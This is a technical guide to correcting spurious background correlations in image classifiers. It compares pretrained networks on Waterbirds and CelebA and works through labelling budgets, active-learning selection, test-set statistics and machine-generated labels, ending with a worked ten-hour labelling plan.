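| Vision transformer, small | Xuan and colleagues | 85.5% | 92.1% (SLIM) | 6.6 |
| CLIP | Zaazou and Thomas | 72.6% | 91.3% (DFR) | 18.7 |
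| SigLIP 2 | Zaazou and Thomas | 70.3% | 92.2% (DFR) | 21.9 |

In the first two papers, the gain is about a quarter as large with the newer network as with the older one. Group DRO reached 91.3% with the small vision transformer, so group labels and yes-no judgements were again about equally useful.

CLIP and SigLIP 2 do not follow this trend. SigLIP 2, a 2025 network that, like CLIP, learns from images and captions, starts 15 points below the small vision transformer. The table shows both networks' results from training a classifier on top and then adjusting the whole network, which was the better of two standard methods. Training only the classifier gave 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2.

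The design of the network doesn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy either. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 72.6% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. A larger vision transformer reached only 49.4% when pretrained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 69.9% when pretrained on the version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A developer therefore has to measure worst-group accuracy for the particular network.

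With group labels, the results are much more similar. A ResNet-50 with DFR reached 89.6% in SLIM's comparison, close to CLIP's 91.3% and SigLIP 2's 92.2%. It also beat both newer networks by at least 17 points when they had no group labels, so on this dataset 1.6 hours of group labeling helped more than a decade of better pretraining did.

Zaazou and Thomas offer an explanation for why backgrounds still matter so much. They fed networks an object alone, a background alone, and the two combined, which gave three lists of features: v<sub>a</sub>, v<sub>b</sub> and v<sub>ab</sub>. They then measured how closely the third list pointed in the same direction as the sum of the other two:

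$$S = \frac{v_{ab} \cdot (v_a + v_b)}{\|v_{ab}\| \, \|v_a + v_b\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the combined features point in exactly the same direction as the sum. Over 300,000 combinations, medium-sized vision transformers averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels. If CLIP and SigLIP 2 store the bird and the background as separate features, a classifier trained on skewed data can easily learn to rely on the background, and DFR can just as easily reduce that reliance, which fits DFR's good results.

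The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because features from CLIP-like networks all point in roughly similar directions. If any two pictures had a similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure), the features of an unrelated picture would score 0.76 on this measure. Part of the difference between the networks may come from this general similarity.

The newer networks fail badly when the training images contain no exceptions. On Waterbirds-100%, the unmodified features gave a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% for CLIP and 21.9% for SigLIP 2, well below chance. Zaazou and Thomas also built a dataset by pasting men and women from COCO onto stereotypical backgrounds, such as kitchens for women. When 95% of the training images followed the stereotype, standard training reached at most 54.2% with CLIP and 41.2% with SigLIP 2. DFR raised these figures to 66.8% and 71.4%, so the labels added 30 points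 for SigLIP 2.

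## Planning a labelling round and checking that it worked

A labelling budget has to cover the labels that correct the network and the group labels that show whether the correction worked. The test set can easily cost more than the training labels, because someone has to find enough images from the rarest group. A developer should estimate that cost before choosing a labelling format.

### Find the suspected feature

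Looking through the validation images that the network gets wrong takes the least effort of any way to search for spurious features. Captions can extend the search to the whole dataset. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe every training image in a sentence. They then used a language model to pick out the keywords and calculated how strongly each keyword correlated with the class. On Waterbirds, the coefficients included 0.58 for "tree" with landbirds and 0.46 for "water" with waterbirds.

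The true backgrounds have a correlation of 0.87 with the class, but captions show only part of this pattern because they describe the same background in different words or leave it out. A low threshold for flagging words therefore makes sense. On MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, a threshold of 0.2 flagged 16 words, including "bed", "bike" and "leash". With a threshold of 0.33, the filter no longer removed any concepts, and worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.2%.

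A person should still read the list. Kim and colleagues' automatic filter removed "a beach or ocean scene" from the Waterbirds concepts, but it also removed "a green body color", which describes the bird.

A correlation in the data shows only that the network could use a feature. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also extracts objects and settings from captions, but then looks for those that a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) wrongly associates with a class. For an ordinary classifier, a developer can compare accuracy on images of the same class with and without the keyword. A large gap is a good reason to label that feature.

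### Decide whether people can name and locate it

| Question | Answer | Format it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone name the feature and list its values? | Yes, a few values | Group labels |
| | Yes, but too many values to list | Yes-no judgements or boxes |
| | No | Yes-no judgements or altered images |
| Where is it in the image? | Well away from the object | Yes-no judgements or boxes |
| | Close around the object | Masks |
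| | On the object, or everywhere, like a stain | Group labels, or altered images if nobody can name it |
| Does the network already look at the object in some images? | Yes | Yes-no judgements |
| | Almost never | Boxes or masks |
| Who can recognise it? | Anyone, although the class needs an expert | Group labels from crowd workers |

If the answers conflict, the choice of label should usually depend on where the spurious feature is, because a box or mask that includes the feature cannot correct for it at all, while a long list of values only makes group labels slower to collect and less consistent.

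### Count the rare groups

Labelling 300 random images by group takes about 25 minutes. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the sample will contain three of its images on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. If none appear, the developer should plan for a share below 1% or look for new images. When a group is empty, using masks to swap backgrounds is a better choice than reweighting.

An annotator has to look through about 10,000 random images to find 100 from a group that makes up 1% of the data, which takes 13.6 hours at 4.9 seconds per image. Chance can easily raise or lower the number of images by 1,000. Existing class labels make the search much shorter. For example, an annotator who looks only at waterbirds needs about 2,000 images, or 2.7 hours, to find 100 waterbirds on land.

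A second spurious feature sharply raises the cost of labelling. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) says that several spurious features are fundamentally harder to deal with than one because the number of groups grows. If 5% of a class breaks each of two independent patterns, only 0.25% breaks both, so finding 100 such images would mean searching 40,000 images of that class.

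#### How many images a test needs

A group's measured accuracy depends partly on which images happen to be in the test set. For a true accuracy p and n images, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, and the test set has 642. If a classifier's true accuracy on this group is 90%, the standard error is √(0.09/133) = 2.6 points on the validation set and √(0.09/642) = 1.2 points on the test set. The measured accuracy will therefore usually fall between 85% and 95% on the validation set, and between 88% and 92% on the test set.

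The next table shows how far apart two networks' scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, if each network is tested on its own set of images. The last two columns assume that the group makes up 1% of the data and that nobody has labelled the classes.

| Images from the group | Standard error at 90% | Gap needed | Random images to label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
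| 25 | 6.0 points | 17 points | 2,500 | 3.4 h |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 10,000 | 13.6 h |
| 133 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 13,300 | 18 h |
| 180 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 18,000 | 25 h |
| 642 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 64,200 | 87 h |

To detect an improvement four times out of five, the true gap has to be even larger, about 10 points with 133 images and 5 points with 642.

LaBonte and colleagues list 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, which matches the row with 180 images. If blond men are the worst group, SLIM's 0.6-point lead over Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA is a difference of about one correctly classified image.

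### Run a pilot

In a pilot, two people should label the same 100 or so images in the chosen format. This shows where annotators disagree and gives a time per image to use in the budget instead of the published times.

If annotators often disagree about the background, the list of options may need rewording. If agreement stays low, as it did with NICO's eight surroundings, yes-no judgements are probably better. The pilot also shows whether annotators approve enough saliency maps for yes-no judgements to work. If drawing boxes takes nearly as long as correcting machine-made masks, the masks are worth the extra time.

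### Choose which images to label

Random sampling uses most of the labels on images that follow the spurious pattern. SLIM avoids this by clustering similar images and collecting a label for one from each cluster. Another option is to label the images the network gets wrong. Labelling only the 257 images in Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds would take 21 minutes and still cover most of the waterbirds on land.

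A developer can use the network's errors to choose images only if the class labels already exist. *Active learning* selects from images that have no labels yet. The network scores these images, people label the highest-scoring ones, and the developer retrains the network and repeats the process.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled images and added 500 in batches of 100. They recorded how many of the added images broke the spurious pattern:

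| Selection rule | What it picks | Share that break the pattern | Labels needed to find 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any image | 3.6% | 2,800 |
| BADGE | Images that would change the network most, in different ways | 30.0% | 330 |
| Confidence | Images the network is least sure about | 35.8% | 280 |
| CoreSet | Images that best cover the whole pool | 54.4% | 180 |

Active selection therefore found exceptions with 8 to 15 times fewer labels, but finding them did not always help. With ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, accuracy on images that break the pattern was 43.8% after random selection and 39.1% after BADGE. Chew and Wang explain that a batch of 100 has little effect among thousands of older images, and that a large network can memorise it.

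Their method, CAML, keeps the new batch separate. For a single batch, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on the new images after a trial training step on the old ones. It is low only if what the network learns from the old images also works on the exceptions. With CAML, accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 57.8% when images were selected at random and to 69.0% when they were selected with BADGE.

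#### When the network is confidently wrong

In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) are more critical of selecting images by uncertainty. A network that relies on water in the background may classify a landbird on a lake as a waterbird with high confidence, so this method would never select the image for the label that would correct the error.

Their remedy uses metadata, such as the camera or hospital an image came from. They run the network many times on each image with random parts switched off and calculate the average entropy of its predictions, which is high when the network is unsure. They then average these scores for each source and label images from the source with the highest average.

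Suppose a network gives its preferred class these probabilities on four photographs from each of two cameras (all invented):

| Source | Probabilities | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Camera B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.26 |

Ordinary uncertainty sampling would pick the last photograph from camera A. Averaging the uncertainty for each camera would pick camera B, because the network is slightly unsure about most of its images, which suggests an unfamiliar kind of scene.

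They counted the labels needed to reach a given accuracy on the worst group of ColoredMNIST, a set of digits with misleading colours, and on the worst hospital in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images:

| Selection | ColoredMNIST: 60% | ColoredMNIST: 70% | Camelyon17: 70% | Camelyon17: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 21 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | 5 | 464 |
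| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | 48 | 370 |
| Random | Not reached | Not reached | 35 | Not reached |

Choosing the most uncertain source took about three quarters fewer labels than equal sampling on ColoredMNIST, and 86% fewer at the highest level on Camelyon17. Equal sampling was quicker at first on Camelyon17, so it may be better for a very small budget. Picking uncertain images also beat random selection in most columns, so the two papers' results conflict less than their explanations do.

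The savings on ColoredMNIST depend on unusually informative metadata, because one of the four sources held all the exceptions. When Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed the sources, the advantage shrank. They also counted class labels, not group labels. If a dataset already has class labels, researchers could use the same scores to choose which images get group labels, but these experiments do not test that.

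Active selection can also make results more consistent. When LaBonte and colleagues selected SELF's images at random on CelebA, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.2%, with a spread of 6.4 points between runs. Selecting them by disagreement raised that average by 3.7 points and cut the spread to 0.9 points.

### Label in batches and stop when the gain levels off

After the pilot, each batch can be about as large as all the earlier ones together, for example 60 images, then 60 more, then 120. The developer retrains after each batch and compares worst-group accuracy on the tuning images. Doubling the total works well because the first labels usually help most. SSA's gains on Waterbirds, for instance, had levelled off by 120 group labels.

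However, a small tuning set cannot show a gain of one or two points, because with 133 images in the worst group the standard error is larger than that. Averaging over several training runs removes some of the noise, but not the noise from having few images. If two batches in a row bring no visible gain, the remaining hours are probably better spent on the test set.

Even methods that train without group labels need some to choose their settings, and Nam and colleagues describe these labels as critical to worst-group performance. For methods that infer groups, Joshi and colleagues found that evaluating the inferred groups directly makes choosing the settings about 100 times more efficient.

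### Test on images chosen at random

Before training, the developer should set aside a random sample of each class as test images. Images chosen by active learning are unusually hard for the network, so they would make its accuracy look too low. Images that a machine picked out as "bird on land" tend to have obvious backgrounds, which could distort the result in either direction.

Wrong group labels can make a poor network look good. Suppose 5% of the images in a class are exceptions, meaning they lack the class's usual background, and annotators mislabel 5% of the backgrounds. About half of the images labelled as exceptions are then ordinary ones. If the network's true accuracy is 60% on exceptions and 95% on the rest, its measured accuracy on the images labelled as exceptions is 77.5%. If a second person checks just these images and only those on which both agree are kept, the measured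 accuracy falls to about 62%.

Both networks should be tested on the same images, because many images are easy or hard for both. Let b be the number of images that only the new network gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With n = 133, b = 14 and c = 4, the new network is 7.5 percentage points better and the standard error is 3.1 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two networks had reached these same accuracies on separate sets of images, the standard error would be 4.2 points and the result would be inconclusive.

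The lowest of several measured accuracies also tends to be too low. If a network's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups with 133 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%. With 16 such groups, it will average about 85%. Reporting every group's accuracy and number of images lets readers judge how large this error might be.

If the worst group has not improved, the network may rely on a second spurious feature. Repeating the keyword search on the remaining errors is a quick way to check for one. If a different group is now the worst, the correction may have been too strong.

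### What pretrained models can supply

#### Group labels

A vision-language model can label backgrounds if someone names them first. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, gave CLIP descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and labelled each image with the closer one. They then kept CLIP fixed and trained only the text that describes each class, giving each image in group g a weight proportional to

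$$\frac{1}{N_g}\, e^{\eta\,(1 - \bar{p}_g)}$$

Here N<sub>g</sub> is the size of the group, p̄<sub>g</sub> is the average probability the classifier gives to the true class, and η controls how much weight difficult groups get. Small groups and groups with many errors therefore get more weight.

| Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct group labels in the worst group: CLIP | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% |
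| The same: clustering of features | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% |
| The same: a first network's errors | 16.1% | 16.5% | 40.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy with CLIP's labels | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy of group DRO with true labels | 87.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Machine labels were almost as good as true labels for training, even on Waterbirds, where CLIP mislabelled more than a quarter of one group. They are much less suitable for testing, because such errors would distort the result.

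#### Concept labels

Kim and colleagues used LLaVA to label concepts, such as wing colour, for a concept bottleneck model. LLaVA answered 428 questions about each Waterbirds image, which took 180 seconds per image on two GPUs, or 295 hours for 5,914 images. Each answer took about 0.4 seconds, so asking one question about the background of every image would take about 41 minutes.

When Kim and colleagues checked LLaVA's labels for 112 concepts against human labels, LLaVA had found 92% of the concepts that were present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with LLaVA's labels and 85.0% with human labels for the same concepts. A longer list of concepts raised the accuracy with LLaVA's labels to 83.2%, still below the 91.4% they list for group DRO.

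A machine annotator can also have the bias its labels are supposed to correct. When Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA directly whether each bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it correctly classified only 4% of the landbirds pictured against water.

Removing the background before asking a model to label an image can help. In a test with can openers and letter openers, LLaVA often mistook a wooden table for a wooden tool. Kim and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a model that finds a named object, to draw a box around the tool and SAM to cut it out. The share of can openers that LLaVA called wooden fell from 21% to 3%. Correcting the labels for two concepts in this way raised worst-group accuracy from 80% to 90%.

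#### Masks and attention maps

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, also use Grounding DINO and SAM to find the bird, but they correct each image at test time instead of training a network. They alter the background until CLIP scores it as equally similar to the descriptions of both classes, put the original bird back, and classify the result with CLIP. Altering the background takes less than 70 milliseconds per image on one A100 GPU.

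Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA, where a different model outlined the hair. Showing CLIP only the cut-out bird raised Waterbirds accuracy to 56.5%, less than half of the full gain. With a smaller version of CLIP, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 36.4%. Developers who can train a network will probably do better with group labels, even machine-generated ones.

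GALS, the method from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaces hand-drawn attention maps with maps that CLIP produces from a text prompt such as "a photo of a bird". The classifier is trained to focus on the regions these maps highlight. This needs no annotators, but the maps can be wrong. In some of Wu and Cai's examples, CLIP's heat maps highlighted only the background. Having a person approve or reject each map would still be much faster than drawing masks.

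### Ten hours for 20,000 images

Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of sheep and 10,000 of goats, all with class labels. The keyword search suggests that most sheep are on grass and most goats are on rock. People can name the background and it has two values, so the developer chooses group labels. The plan assumes that 5% of each class has the other background, that each label takes 4.9 seconds, and that annotators are right 95% of the time.

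| Step | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the keyword list and look through errors | – | 30 min (assumed) |
| Pilot and count: two people label the same 150 sheep and 150 goats | 600 | 49 min |
| Pilot: judge 50 saliency maps, in case group labels prove unreliable | 50 | 4 min |
| Test set: 1,850 more random images of each class | 3,700 | 5 h 2 min |
| Training and tuning: 1,000 images of each class | 2,000 | 2 h 43 min |
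| Second label for every apparent exception | About 540 | 44 min |
| Total | | 9 h 52 min |

The 300 pilot images become part of the test set. After the second check, the test set should contain about 95 sheep on rock and 95 goats on grass, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points for each group at 90% accuracy. This is precise enough to confirm a rise from 70% to 90%, but not to choose between two methods that differ by three points. If only 2% of each class had the less common background, each rare group would have about 40 test images before the check, and the standard error would be nearly five points.

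The training and tuning labels include about 48 apparent exceptions per class. The developer keeps these images out of the network's own training set and uses half to retrain the last layer and half for tuning.

About 6.3 of the ten hours go to the test set and three to training and tuning. Those three hours would be enough for about 1,500 boxes or 136 hand-drawn masks. SLIM would need only 15 minutes of labelling, assuming 200 yes-no judgements are enough, but the test set would still take about 6.3 hours and tuning would still need some group labels.

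A vision-language model could shorten the search for training images. If it labels 85% of the backgrounds correctly in every group (an assumed figure, close to CLIP's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift), about 23% of the images it flags as exceptions would be real exceptions, compared with 5% of random images. Annotators would then find 50 exceptions per class by checking about 440 flagged images in total, which would take 36 minutes instead of 2 hours 43 minutes. If they used the time saved to label more random test images, each rare test group would grow from about 95 images to about 130.
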